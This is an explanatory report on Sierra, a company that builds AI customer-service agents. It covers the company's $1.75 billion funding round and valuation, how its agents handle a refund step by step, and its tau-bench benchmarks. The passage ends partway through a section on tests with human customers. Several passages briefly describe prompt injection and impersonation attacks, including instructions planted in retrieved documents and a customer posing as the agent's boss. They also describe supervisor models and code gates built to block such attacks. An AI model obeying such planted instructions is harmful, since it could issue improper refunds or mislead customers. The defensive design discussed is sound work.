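# Sierra's $1.75 billion funding round at a $30 billion valuation

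## The November 2026 funding round and the terms needed to read it

On 23 November 2026 Sierra, a San Francisco software company, announced that it was raising $1.75 billion from investors at a $30 billion valuation. Sierra sells AI agents for customer service. These agents use a language model to converse with a large company's customers, by phone or in writing, and can act in the company's systems, for example by issuing a refund. Its founders are Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the business-software firm Salesforce who now chairs OpenAI's board, and Clay Bavor, a former Google executive who ran Google Labs.

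The founders gave the terms in a short blog post, Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026). A funding round is a sale of shares to a group of investors, normally on the same terms. Startups letter their rounds in order, so a Series F comes fairly late in a company's time as a private business. The lead investor negotiates the price with the company and usually contributes one of the largest sums, and the other investors then accept or decline the terms. Two venture capital firms, Greenoaks and Lightspeed Venture Partners, lead this round. Benchmark, Sequoia, GV (the venture arm of Google's parent, Alphabet) and Tiger Global, all of which have led Sierra rounds before, are investing again.

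Greenoaks already owns Sierra shares. It led a $175 million round in 2024 at a $4.5 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent startup Sierra raises $350M in funding at $10B valuation* (2025). A high price in November raises the paper value of that stake, so Greenoaks has somewhat less reason than a new investor to bargain hard. Sierra does not name Lightspeed among its previous lead investors, so Lightspeed's agreement to the price is slightly better evidence of Sierra's value. It is hard to judge how much better, because Sierra has not said what each firm is contributing or whether Lightspeed already held a smaller stake.

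### Whether the round has closed

Sierra wrote "We're raising", in the present tense, and as of early December 2026 it has not announced a closing. A round closes when the investors hand over the money and the company issues the shares, which can happen weeks after they agree on a price.

Press reports differ on whether the round is complete. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents*, followed Sierra's wording in the body of the article, writing that the company "is raising" the money. On the Chinese technology site DoNews, 杨 (2026), in *Sierra 完成 17.5 亿美元 F 轮融资，估值达 300 亿美元*, wrote that Sierra had announced the completion of the round. Sierra's post contains no such statement, and the DoNews article gives no other source, so this is probably a loose rendering of the announcement.

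The November round will very likely close, as an earlier one did. In September 2025 Sierra also confirmed that it was "raising" $350 million, and by the following May SiliconANGLE's *AI agent startup Sierra valued at $15B in new $950M funding round* (2026) described the $350 million round as closed. Until Sierra confirms that the November round has closed, the $1.75 billion is an announced sum, and the final amount could differ.

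### Pre-money and post-money

A valuation can include the new investment or leave it out. The pre-money valuation is the value that the investors and the company put on the business before the new cash arrives. The post-money valuation adds the cash:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

The investors' share of the company follows from it:

investors' stake = money invested ÷ post-money valuation

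Sierra did not say whether its $30 billion valuation is pre-money or post-money. The two differ by $1.75 billion, which affects both the stake the investors get and the increase from Sierra's $15.8 billion post-money valuation in May 2026. The figures below assume that Sierra receives the whole $1.75 billion in exchange for new shares.

| | If $30 billion is post-money | If $30 billion is pre-money |
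|---|---|---|
| Value before the new money | $28.25 billion | $30 billion |
| Value after the new money | $30 billion | $31.75 billion |
| Stake that the investors buy | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Rise from May's $15.8 billion to the value before the new money | 79% | 90% |

The $30 billion valuation is probably post-money, meaning it includes the new cash. The DoNews article calls it post-money, but this is weak evidence because the article also reported that the round was complete, which Sierra had not announced. Better evidence comes from how Sierra's side described the May round. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, gave that valuation as $15.8 billion post-money, and Fenwick, the law firm that represented Sierra in the deal, put it at "over $15 billion". Subtracting the $950 million raised in May gives a pre-money valuation of $14.85 billion, so Fenwick's phrase fits only the post-money figure. If Sierra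 described the November round the same way, the $30 billion is also post-money. This is an inference from one earlier round, and a statement from Sierra could confirm or refute it.

The choice also affects how fast Sierra's value appears to have risen. International Business Times' *Salesforce Ex-CEO's AI Startup Sierra Hits $30 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that the valuation had doubled in six months, using a May figure of more than $15 billion. Stanciuc used $15.8 billion and wrote "almost double", which is closer because $30 billion is 1.9 times $15.8 billion. But if the $30 billion is post-money, that ratio counts the investors' $1.75 billion in cash as part of the increase. A fairer comparison is between Sierra's value just after the May round, $15.8 billion, and its value just before the November round, $28.25 billion, which is an increase of 79%.

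That 79% is also roughly the paper gain, in less than seven months, of anyone who held Sierra shares throughout. The gain would be smaller if Sierra has issued more shares since May, for instance by granting stock to staff, because the same value would then be divided among more shares.

### Where the money goes

Investors in a private company can buy new shares from the company or existing shares from people who already hold them, such as employees and early backers. Only buying new shares puts cash into the business. In October 2026 the defence company Anduril arranged a deal for only existing shares, a $1.3 billion offer to buy stock from employees (Dina, 2026, *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*). Many rounds combine both kinds of purchase in one headline sum.

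Sierra has not said whether any of its $1.75 billion will buy existing shares. If $500 million did, Sierra would receive $1.25 billion. With a post-money valuation of $30 billion, the investors would still own 5.8%, but the value before the new money would be $28.75 billion, a rise of 82% since May. The valuation figures would change only a little, but the practical difference would be larger because Sierra would have $500 million less to spend than the headline amount.

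Sierra did not state a purpose for the November funding. After the May round, Fenwick wrote that Sierra would invest in becoming "the global standard" for companies that want to change their customer experience with AI, and Quartz reported Taylor's view that the capital would extend Sierra's lead. Neither statement includes a budget. The November post also gives no figures for profit, loss or cash, so outsiders cannot tell whether Sierra needs the $1.75 billion to cover losses, wants it for expansion, or is raising it mainly because the valuation is favorable.

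### What a private valuation measures

A group of investors is paying $1.75 billion for about one-seventeenth of Sierra. The $30 billion valuation comes from applying their price per share to every share in the company. Sierra has not published its share count, but if it had one billion shares after the deal, the price would be $30 a share and the new investors would hold about 58 million shares. The other 942 million, held by founders, staff and earlier investors, would also be valued at $30 each, even if no one in this deal offered to buy them at that price.

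A public company's valuation is calculated the same way, but trading changes its share price throughout the day. Sierra's share price comes from one negotiation and stays the same until the next one.

Another reason for caution is that the shares in the multiplication are often not alike. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights that the ordinary shares of founders and employees lack. The most common is a liquidation preference, which means that if another company buys the startup, preferred holders can take back what they paid before ordinary holders get anything. Sierra has not disclosed the rights attached to its new shares. An invented example with standard terms shows why these rights matter.

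If Sierra sold itself for $10 billion and only the new investors had a preference, they could recover their full $1.75 billion before other shareholders were paid. Their 5.8% stake alone would bring them about $583 million, so they would use the preference. That would leave $8.25 billion for the other 942 million shares, or about $8.76 each, while the new investors would get back the full $30 per share. In a sale above $30 billion, the preference would be worthless because the investors would get more by taking their percentage.

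So the $30 buys a share and some insurance against a bad outcome. An ordinary share lacks that insurance and is worth less than $30, so a valuation that prices every share at $30 overstates their total worth. The size of the overstatement depends on how likely a cheap sale is. It may be small for a company that later lists its stock, since preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones at a listing.

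New investors in the same round sometimes pay different prices. Dina (2026), in *Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round*, described a planned sale of shares in Baseten, an AI infrastructure company, at two prices, with a valuation of "up to" $30 billion, compared with $13 billion in June. A headline valuation based on the higher price is greater than the valuation implied by the average price investors paid. Sierra gave a single figure without "up to", and there is no sign that it sold shares at a second price.

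### Annual recurring revenue and the ARR multiple

Investors judge whether a $30 billion valuation is high or low by comparing it with the size of the business. For young software companies, the usual measure of size is annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is the yearly value of a company's continuing contracts or of its current rate of sales. Sierra reported ARR of "over $400M" and says it passed that level in October 2026.

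ARR is easy to mistake for revenue, as in the line under Stanciuc's headline, where Sierra's "yearly revenue" passes $400 million. An ARR of $400 million in October means that Sierra's recurring revenue was then about $33 million a month. Its ARR was much lower earlier in the year (SiliconANGLE reported $150 million in May), so its revenue for the whole of 2026 should be well below $400 million. Accountants do not audit ARR the way they audit revenue, and private companies define it in different ways.

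The ARR multiple is the valuation divided by ARR. For Sierra, $30 billion divided by $400 million is 75, so investors are paying $75 for each dollar of yearly recurring business. Sierra's ARR was already above $400 million, so the true multiple is somewhat below 75 if the $30 billion is post-money. Analysts use the multiple to compare companies of different sizes, but it is only as reliable as the ARR figure. If a stricter definition cut Sierra's ARR to $300 million, the same valuation would be 100 times ARR. The multiple also leaves out costs, so two companies with equal multiples can have very different prospects of making a profit.

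### Sierra's case for the round

Taylor and Bavor gave three reasons for the company's growth. First, Sierra charges for outcomes, such as a solved problem or a paid insurance claim, which they say aligns its interests with its customers'. Second, any team in a customer's business can create an agent by setting goals and limits on Sierra's platform, and Sierra's AI tool, Ghostwriter, then builds, tests and deploys it. Third, Sierra adapts how it works to each customer and chooses the underlying language models itself, so agents can go live within weeks.

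They also answered the worry that AI is a bubble, meaning that the enormous sums going into it will not earn an adequate return. They said some of the oldest and most heavily regulated companies are adopting AI the fastest, and listed sixteen customers with roots in the eighteenth or nineteenth century, from the bank BNY (1784) to Cox Automotive (1898).

The list is decent evidence of demand. Banks and health insurers face legal penalties when they mistreat customers, so they have reason to be slow to adopt software that talks to the public. But Sierra did not say how much any of the sixteen customers spends, how many of their conversations its agents handle, or how much they have saved. Adoption also doesn't determine whether the investors will earn a return, because that depends on the price they paid. Many investors in 1999 were right that businesses would move onto the internet but still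 lost most of their money. Taylor was a Stanford student during that dot-com boom, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chairman Says a Dot-Com-Like Bust Wouldn’t Be All Bad* (2025) reported his view that a similar bust in AI would have some benefits.

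## 2023 and 2024: the company's start and how its agents work

Taylor and Bavor met at Google in 2005 and founded Sierra together in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They decided to start a company during a long lunch in Palo Alto. Robison (2024), in *Ex-Salesforce co-CEO Bret Taylor and longtime Googler Clay Bavor raised $110 million*, dated the lunch to January 2023, just after Taylor resigned from Salesforce. Bavor recalled them meeting in December 2022 in a mid-2024 podcast episode by Sequoia Capital, one of Sierra's investors, titled *Sierra Co-Founder Clay Bavor on Making Customer-Facing AI Agents Delightful*. He left Google in March 2023.

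Sierra launched publicly on 13 February 2024 with 30 employees, $110 million from investors and four named customers: the diet company WeightWatchers, the satellite-radio broadcaster SiriusXM, the speaker maker Sonos and the shoe brand OluKai. The company told Robison that its agents were already holding hundreds of thousands of conversations a month.

Sierra built each agent itself, while many software startups sell tools and leave customers to do the building. Bavor compared this to furniture, saying that anyone can buy lumber and fabric and make a couch, but most people just want to buy one. The approach suited companies with no AI engineers of their own. It also made Sierra's growth depend on how many engineers it could hire, and much of its later product work has gone into reducing that dependence.

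### What phone menus and scripted chatbots could not do

A phone menu ("press 1 for billing") offers a fixed list, and a caller whose problem is not on the list is stuck. Scripted chatbots let customers type whole sentences, but use them only to choose a branch of a prewritten flowchart. According to Sierra's blog post *Context engineering*, the software usually passes problems outside the flowchart to a human, and each added procedure makes the system harder to manage.

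Flowcharts grow quickly. How a company handles a shoe return, for example, might depend on whether the return is late, whether the customer has worn the shoes, whether they were a gift, whether they were on sale and whether the customer has bought before. Those five yes-or-no questions give up to 32 combinations, and customers will mention the facts in any order or leave some out. Companies put up with these systems because calls handled by a person are expensive, at between $10 and $20 each according to Sierra's *Building more human voice experiences*.

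Language models can handle free wording and unforeseen combinations, but on their own they perform poorly in customer service. Bavor told Sequoia Capital about an early Sierra prototype that had five steps to follow for a return. It skipped to the last step and tried to return shoes for "johndoe@example.com" with the order number 123-4567, having made up both the address and the number. He also cited Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a bereaved passenger more generous terms than the airline's real policy. The passenger claimed the money and won the case.

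Retrieval-augmented generation helps keep the model from inventing policies. Software searches the company's documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model before it answers. An agent built this way can explain the return policy, but as Sierra's *Meet the AI agent engineer* points out, it can't return the package. To do that, it needs a connection to the company's order system and safeguards against misusing that connection.

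Sierra gives the model a goal, such as completing a return, along with guardrails, and lets it work out how to handle the conversation. The company's software controls what the model can see and do at each moment. At the start of a conversation, the agent has only general policies, a few basic tools and instructions on tone. The software adds more material when a condition is met, for example when the customer mentions a return or proves who they are. It holds material back until then because models recall and apply information less accurately as they are given more of it.

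### A late return, step by step

The shop and customer in this example are invented, but the parts of the agent come from Sierra's descriptions. A customer wants a refund on $120 running shoes that arrived 38 days ago. The limit on the shop's website is 30 days, but staff allow repeat customers 45 days and send later requests to a manager. Bavor described an unpublished rule like this one to Sequoia Capital as "the policy behind the policy".

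Before the agent replies to a customer's first message, a separate language model, which Sierra calls a supervisor, checks the message for signs of abuse, such as a customer posing as the agent's boss to change a policy. The check relies on a model's judgment, so it can miss abuse.

The agent then has to establish who is writing. The language model recognizes a return request, asks for an email address and order number, and can understand the answer however the customer phrases it. Ordinary code compares the details with the customer record. Sierra's *Defense in depth in the age of agents* explains that code keeps the tools that change an account unavailable to the agent until the details match. A stranger might persuade the model that he is the customer, but the model would still have no refund tool to use. The protection still depends on the strength of the identity check. If the shop accepts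 an email address and an order number, anyone who finds the packing slip and knows the customer's email address can pass.

Once the customer passes the check, the software gives the model the return policy and return tools. Code controls when the account tools become available, and the model interprets the policy. Retrieving an outdated article will mislead the agent, and an instruction planted in a retrieved document could redirect it.

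Next the model identifies what information is still missing, such as whether the customer has worn the shoes outside or would accept an exchange. No one has scripted the order of these questions. Sierra wants the agent to follow the spirit of the instructions for routine procedures. For example, Sierra's *From LLMs to enterprise-grade agents* says it would be unwise to keep asking a frustrated customer for an order number. The agent must be strictest with attempted fraud and prompt injection, where a user hides instructions to the model in a message, even if its reply sounds robotic.

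The model now requests the order details by choosing a lookup tool and filling in the order number. Code runs the lookup, which shows that the shoes arrived 38 days ago and that this is the customer's third purchase. In its launch post, Sierra called these interactions with company records deterministic, meaning that fixed code governs them and handles the same request the same way every time. Code can also require the calls to happen in a set order. These controls would block the early prototype's mistake, because the invented order number would match nothing and the refund step would be unavailable until the lookup had succeeded.

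Either the model or the code can determine whether 38 days is too late. The shop could write the 45-day rule in plain English in the model's instructions. The model could then take unusual circumstances into account, but the rule would sit in the same block of text as the customer's messages, and Sierra acknowledges that an insistent message can compete with it for the model's attention. Or the shop could put the limit inside the refund tool, where code would check the dates and purchase history and return yes or no. Customers then couldn't extend the limit by pleading, and the model couldn't reveal the unpublished rule because it would not have access to it. But the code would cover only the cases someone thought of, so a customer who spent the month in hospital would be refused or transferred. Sierra's toolkit allows both designs, though the second looks safer for a rule that involves money.

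Here the code returns a yes, and the model drafts an offer to refund $120 to the original card. A second supervisor checks the draft before the customer sees it, and can block it, rewrite it or steer the agent toward a better answer. Code then scans the text for sensitive data such as a full card number.

After the customer accepts, the model calls the refund tool, and code issues the refund, creates a shipping label and sends back a confirmation number. The model writes the closing message from that response and should not write it earlier, because it could then announce a refund that never went through. Where a regulator requires exact wording, Sierra's software can bypass the model and send fixed text.

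If the shoes had arrived 60 days ago, the shop's rule would have sent the case to a manager. Code can force that escalation, and the model can also escalate on its own, for example when the customer is getting angry. In both cases the agent writes a summary for the employee so the customer does not have to explain everything again.

### How much the supervisors help

Sierra likes to say that the solution to many problems with AI is more AI. Bavor reasoned that language models are better at finding errors in their output than at avoiding them, much as a person catches mistakes when rereading an email.

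Sierra illustrated the benefit of a supervisor with a simplified calculation. If the agent answers correctly 90% of the time and the supervisor catches and corrects 90% of the errors, 1% of all answers are still wrong (10% × 10%), so accuracy rises to 99%.

The sum assumes that the supervisor and the agent fail on different cases. If both misread the same ambiguous policy, the supervisor might miss half of the agent's errors, and accuracy would be 95%. The sum also assumes that the supervisor doesn't spoil correct answers. A supervisor that is right 90% of the time will wrongly flag a tenth of the correct answers, which is 9% of all answers. If it spoiled all of these, accuracy would be 81% + 9% = 90%, the same as without a supervisor. Real results should fall between these cases. Sierra concedes that supervisors share some of the limitations they are meant to detect, so it backs them up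 with code.

Sierra notes that at the volumes it handles, a one-in-ten-thousand hallucination will occur every day. It therefore aims to keep the error rate within a limit rather than eliminate errors.

### Testing before release and review afterwards

Conventional software gives the same output for the same input, so a developer can learn a lot from one test of each function. An agent may handle the same return well one day and badly the next. Sierra's *Simulations* describes a test in which one language model plays the customer and another judges the customer's conversation with the agent. The simulated customer for the shoe shop might be impatient, write in French or have no receipt. The judge checks whether the customer reached their goal and whether the agent followed procedure. The company can run each scenario many times and refuse to release a new version that fails. Sierra's researchers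 used a simulated customer in a similar way for tau-bench, a public test of agents.

Models fill two of the three roles, so a pass depends partly on how one model rates another. A more reliable check for a refund is to look in a copy of the order database and see whether the right amount went to the right card.

After release, programs that Sierra calls monitors review every conversation and flag some for people to read. Unlike supervisors, which can stop a bad reply, monitors find it later. Sierra's *Confidence in every conversation* lists four default checks, on coherence, repetition, factual grounding and tone. None of them directly tests whether the customer got the correct refund. A polite, coherent conversation could pass most of them and still end with the wrong amount, so a company has to write its own monitors for the mistakes that cost it money.

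Staff can then correct the agent, for instance by explaining that it misread a warranty. In 2024 Bavor said Sierra turned each correction into a new test so that later versions would not repeat the mistake.

### What voice adds

Sierra's agents handled only text at first. They began answering the phone in October 2024, on the same day the customer-service software company Zendesk announced voice for its own agents, according to The Letter Two's *Sierra Gives Its AI Agents a Voice* (2024). Bavor had estimated that about 80% of customer-service inquiries come by phone. Sierra's *Voice turns one* reported that a year after the launch, the company was handling more calls than chats.

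The agent uses the same policies and connections in both channels, so the shoe return follows the same steps by phone. On a call, the agent also has to turn speech into text, and its reply into speech, without a long silence. After a second or two, callers start to wonder whether the line has dropped, according to a summary by ZenML, which makes machine-learning tools, of a June 2026 podcast interview with Sierra's head of product, Zack Reneau-Wedeen.

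Sierra's *Engineering low-latency voice agents* describes three sources of delay. The software must first decide whether the caller has finished talking, and it can interrupt by deciding too soon or leave a silence by waiting too long. Models then produce an answer, which takes the most time, and another model speaks it. Sierra shortens the middle stage by running independent tasks at once and by guessing what will come next. For example, it can load a known customer's recent orders before the customer asks about them. It may also send one request to several suppliers and use the first valid answer. If the work still takes too long, the agent says something like "let me pull up your order details".

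An agent can safely look things up before the caller finishes speaking, because reading an order changes nothing. It can't issue a refund until the caller has finished speaking and agreed to it.

Interruptions were harder to handle than Sierra expected. Its first voice agents stopped talking whenever they heard a sound, whether it came from the caller, a television or a barking dog. Sierra then trained software to tell speech from other noise, and to distinguish an interruption such as "wait, no" from a murmured "okay, yup" or a remark to someone else in the room. Context also helps the agents interpret misheard words. In one example from Sierra, speech recognition turned a banking customer's "I want to check my balance" into "I want a chicken salad".

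Names and numbers are harder to infer from context. Caitlyn, Kaitlyn, Katelyn and Caitlin sound identical, and an identity check may need an exact match. Sierra's *Voice AI is only as good as what it hears* describes two remedies. The first is to run several speech-recognition systems on the same audio and combine their results. In Sierra's internal tests, this reduced the share of utterances with a meaning-changing error by about 25% compared with the best single system. The second is to give the recognizer the name or address on file in advance. Among Sierra's financial-services agents, this raised the rate of successful verification by more than 25%.

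Sierra has published the increase in successful identity checks but not how often the wrong person passes. A bank would need both figures, because a speech recognizer primed with a customer's address may also transcribe that address when an impostor says something similar. When the audio is too poor, the agent can ask the caller to spell the name or use the keypad.

Some newer models take in speech and produce speech with no text in between. Sierra has put a few into use. Reneau-Wedeen said in the podcast that they worked reliably mainly in English, cost nearly ten times as much as the text-based method, and were worse at using tools and following complex instructions. He expected them to handle no more than half of Sierra's traffic for at least another 18 to 24 months.

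### The constellation of models

In February 2024 a typical Sierra agent used four or five models for each customer message, Robison reported. By 2026 the number was 10 to 15 for each turn of a conversation, according to ZenML's summary. About a third of the calls go to frontier models, the most capable ones available, though one or two calls do most of the reasoning. Another third go to small models that classify things, and the rest are speculative work done in advance, mainly to avoid delays in phone calls.

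Sierra's *Constellation of models* explains the division by what each job demands. The last column applies it to the shoe return.

| Job | What the model must do well | In the shoe return |
|---|---|---|
| Simple decisions and tool use | Respond quickly | Request the order details |
| Classification | Give precise, consistent labels | Spot a suspicious request |
| Reasoning over long documents | Follow detailed rules without adding or dropping any | Apply the return policy |
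| Writing to the customer | Get the tone right | Turn down a refund politely |

*Why the best agents are simpler than you think* (Donner, 2026), a write-up of the podcast, notes that Sierra uses models from several outside suppliers, including Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT series. Sierra also adapts open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for narrower tasks such as searching a company's documents.

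Combining models can make up for their individual weaknesses. The speech recognizer that best transcribed strong northern English accents also tended to output words during silence, so Sierra now runs a second recognizer beside it. One detects whether anyone is speaking, and if so, the software uses the transcript from the other.

Because Sierra uses many suppliers, one of them is often slow or overloaded. When that happens, Sierra's router first tries to get the same model elsewhere. Microsoft's cloud, for example, also offers OpenAI's models. If that fails, the router moves down a list of substitutes that Sierra has already tested for the task. Sierra's *Preserving agent behavior while serving LLMs reliably* says the router will not switch models when only one has a necessary function. It also will not switch once the customer has begun to receive the reply, because the new model could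 change the tone or contradict what came before.

Moving all traffic at once from an overloaded supplier to another would overload the second, and the traffic would swing back once the first recovered. Sierra avoids this with a method long used to control congestion on internet connections. It cuts a supplier's share of traffic sharply when the supplier refuses requests, then raises it in small steps as requests succeed. If there still isn't enough capacity, Sierra drops the least important requests first.

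These measures keep an agent running, but a substitute model may apply the return policy slightly differently. The customer's own simulations are the main way to check for this. According to ZenML's account of the interview, Sierra has found that trying to switch models often exposes gaps in the tests.

### Ghostwriter and the work left for people

In 2024, most of the people who built Sierra's agents were Sierra employees writing code. The company then made it possible to do more of the work without programming. *Agent Studio 2.0* (2025) introduced a version of the Journeys editor that let customers' own staff describe complex procedures in ordinary language, connect the agent to other systems and restore an earlier version if a change went wrong.

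Taylor (2026) announced the next stage, an agent-building tool called Ghostwriter, on 25 March 2026. A company gives it written procedures, call transcripts, recordings or photographs of a whiteboard, and can add instructions in plain English. Ghostwriter picks out the tasks and exceptions in this material, writes the goals, rules and tool connections, and sets when each becomes available. It produces Journeys, which people can read and Sierra's software translates into code. Ghostwriter then generates simulations and runs them in a sandbox, a separate environment where mistakes cannot affect real customers.

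Ghostwriter also revises agents already in use. If customers keep abandoning returns at the same question, a companion tool called Explorer can find the pattern in the conversations. Ghostwriter can then propose a change, test it and prepare it for review. A person at the company still approves it before it goes live, and most of Sierra's largest customers want to review every change, according to ZenML's summary. Sierra expects to let agents make some corrections, such as fixing a contradiction in a help article, by themselves when confidence is high.

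There is some evidence that this makes building agents easier. Sierra's *Takeaways from our Ghostwriter Hackathon* reports that 30 people from 17 companies, some without a technical background, attended a workshop and all left with a working agent. But one of Sierra's engineers had written in *Meet the AI agent engineer* that a demonstration takes about an hour and that the hard part is performing consistently over millions of conversations, which the workshop did not test.

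Much of the remaining human work is deciding what the agent should do. Bavor found that companies almost never had one authoritative manual, and that the real procedures were in the heads of four or five experienced employees. Ghostwriter can detect from the shoe shop's transcripts that staff often accept returns after 38 days, but the transcripts alone don't show whether the shop means to allow 45 days or its staff have been too lenient. A manager has to settle that, then decide who may receive a refund without human approval and for how much. People must also give the agent access to the order system, try to break it before launch, read the conversations that the monitors flag, and take the cases it escalates.

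## From June 2024: testing whether a service agent is reliable

Sierra's simulations test an agent against one company's procedures, so they are little help in comparing one model with another. In June 2024 Sierra's researchers published tau-bench (for tool, agent and user), a benchmark that anyone can run. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) objected in *τ-bench* that earlier benchmarks gave an agent everything it needed in one opening instruction. A service agent has to get the facts from a customer over several messages, obey the company's rules, and handle the same problem consistently from one customer to the next.

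### How tau-bench works

The test covers two invented businesses, an online shop and an airline. The shop has 115 tasks and a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The airline has 50 tasks and a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent gets a written policy and tools for reading or changing the database. A language model (GPT-4 in the original version) plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

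In one retail task, the model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. In the instructions, she is also in debt, sad and brief.

The agent has to find her account and her order, which shows that the bottle cost $54.04. It must then look up the cheapest bed and chair and work out that exchanging them would save $41.64. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. A good agent tells her the two amounts. She chooses the return, and the agent calls the return tool with the right order, item and credit card.

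A program grades the attempt by comparing the final database with the correct one and checking the agent's replies for "54.04" and "41.64". The agent must pass both checks to get any credit. If it exchanges the bed and chair before it notices the limit, it fails, even if it apologizes. Unlike in Sierra's simulations, no model judges the conversation, so sounding right doesn't improve the agent's score.

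Yao and colleagues acknowledged that this method can pass an agent that breaks the policy. The policy requires the customer's explicit consent before a return, but an agent that processes the bottle's return without asking leaves the database in the same state and passes. The method also works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. If the instructions didn't specify a payment card, the simulated customer might name a different card on each run, and the software would mark a proper refund as wrong. To find such cases, the researchers ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and rewrote ambiguous instructions. Later audits showed that they had missed some.

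### Measuring consistency with pass^k

Most benchmarks report an average success rate. Tau-bench also reports pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. The facts of the task stay fixed, but the simulated customer words things differently each time, as real customers with the same problem would.

To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times, count the c successes, and compute:

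pass^k = average over tasks of C(c,k) ÷ C(n,k)

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four attempts at a task, and k is 2. Four attempts form six pairs, and three of those pairs contain only successes, so the estimate is 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. Squaring the observed 75% success rate would give 56%, and with few attempts this shortcut is too high on average.

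An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task will succeed eight times running only 43% of the time (0.9^8). But agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^8:

| Where the failures fall | Average success | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | 43% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 80% of the time | 90% | 58% |
| Nine tasks in ten always succeed, one in ten always fails | 90% | 90% |

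The agent fails one attempt in ten in each row, so pass^8 does not measure how many customers get a bad result. It is more useful as a sign of whether a company can predict which requests will fail. A company whose agent handles everything except gift returns can send those to its staff, but if any request might fail, there is no category it can safely leave to the agent.

Programmers often use a more lenient measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That makes sense for code because a programmer can test several versions and keep one that works, but a service agent normally gets one attempt per customer.

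### What the first tests found in 2024

GPT-4o, the best of the twelve models in the 2024 comparison, completed 61% of retail tasks and 35% of airline tasks, an average of 48%. Its pass^8 in retail was below 25%. If GPT-4o had been equally likely to succeed at every retail task, its pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61^8), so the model must have handled some requests almost every time and others rarely.

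Yao and colleagues read 40 failed retail attempts and traced four to mistakes in the test. In 55% of the other 36, the agent got a detail of the change wrong or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25%, it made the wrong decision. For example, one customer wanted to exchange two items, and the agent used the one exchange allowed per order on the first. In 19%, the agent finished only part of the job, for example by correcting the address on one order but not the others.

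The researchers also ran the tests without the written policy. GPT-4o's retail score fell by only four points, which suggests that it had relied mostly on common sense in those tasks. Its score fell by two-thirds, to 11%, in the airline tasks, where baggage allowances depend on cabin and membership level. A company with unusual rules could therefore learn more from a model's airline score than from its retail score.

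### Tau2-bench and the scores of 2026 models

In June 2025 Sierra released tau2-bench, which adds technical support tasks for a phone company. An agent can't turn off airplane mode on a customer's phone, so the simulated customer now has tools too, and the agent has to talk the customer through using them. An agent can fail by explaining badly, even if it uses its own tools correctly.

By 2026 the best models scored far above GPT-4o's 2024 results. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, tested a range of models in October while preparing a Japanese version of the test. The table gives the models' average success rates on the English tasks, counting an empty reply from the agent as a failure.

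| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3% | 81.3% | 85.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 87.3% | 80.7% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7% | 88.9% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 82.5% | 88.9% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for which results were given only in Japanese, scored 90.7%, 84.5% and 99.4%. None of these figures is strictly comparable with GPT-4o's, because Sierra has revised the tasks since 2024.

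These scores are also averages over three attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's 81% in retail could mean a pass^8 of about 19%, if it is equally likely to fail any task, or 81%, if it always fails the same tasks. Smaller models' scores still drop steeply when they have to succeed repeatedly. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, completed 35% of retail tasks on a single attempt and 13% on four attempts in a row.

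Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a database of AI tests, marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning the best models now score so close to the maximum that the test barely separates them.

### Searching documents and answering the phone

Sierra released harder tasks in March 2026. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* describes two additions, one for finding information and one for voice.

In the earlier tests, the agent was given the whole policy. In the new banking tasks, it has to search 698 internal documents, and it can learn about some tools only by reading those documents. Sierra says the average task requires information from 18.6 documents. For a disputed card payment, for instance, an agent might have to find the right dispute policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in the correct order.

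At launch the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the banking tasks. When the researchers supplied the exact documents for each task, the success rate rose only to 40%, so better searching could have fixed only a minority of the failures. The rest came from misunderstanding the documents or carrying out the steps wrongly.

Scores have since doubled. Barres (2026), a co-author of the benchmark, put the best result at 37.4% in May. By the start of December, Qwen3.8 Max led with 51.3% on the *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, a results page run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, and two other models were within a point of it. The best models still fail about half of the tasks, and this test is closer to working conditions at a bank or an insurer than the shop test is.

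The voice tests present the customer's request as a phone call. As *τ-Voice* (2026) explains, callers say "um", spell out email addresses and talk over the agent, and an early mishearing can ruin the rest of the call. The simulated caller may have an accent, a poor line and café noise in the background.

In the March tests, voice products from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31% to 51% of tasks under ideal conditions and 26% to 38% with realistic noise and interruptions. A text model that answered without extended reasoning completed about 54%, and one that reasoned first completed about 85%. Sierra found that identity checks caused the most trouble, because an agent that mishears one letter of a name or email address can't get into the account.

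In May, Barres wrote that voice agents had closed most of the gap with non-reasoning text models in about eight months. The gap with reasoning models is harder to close because reasoning adds delay. These scores don't apply directly to most of Sierra's phone agents, which work from a transcript of the call.

### Real people in place of simulated customers

All of these tests assume that a language model can stand in for a customer. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues checked this assumption in *Lost in Simulation* (January 2026). They ran the original retail tasks five times each, with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, each played the customer in four of these tasks, chatting with the same agent.

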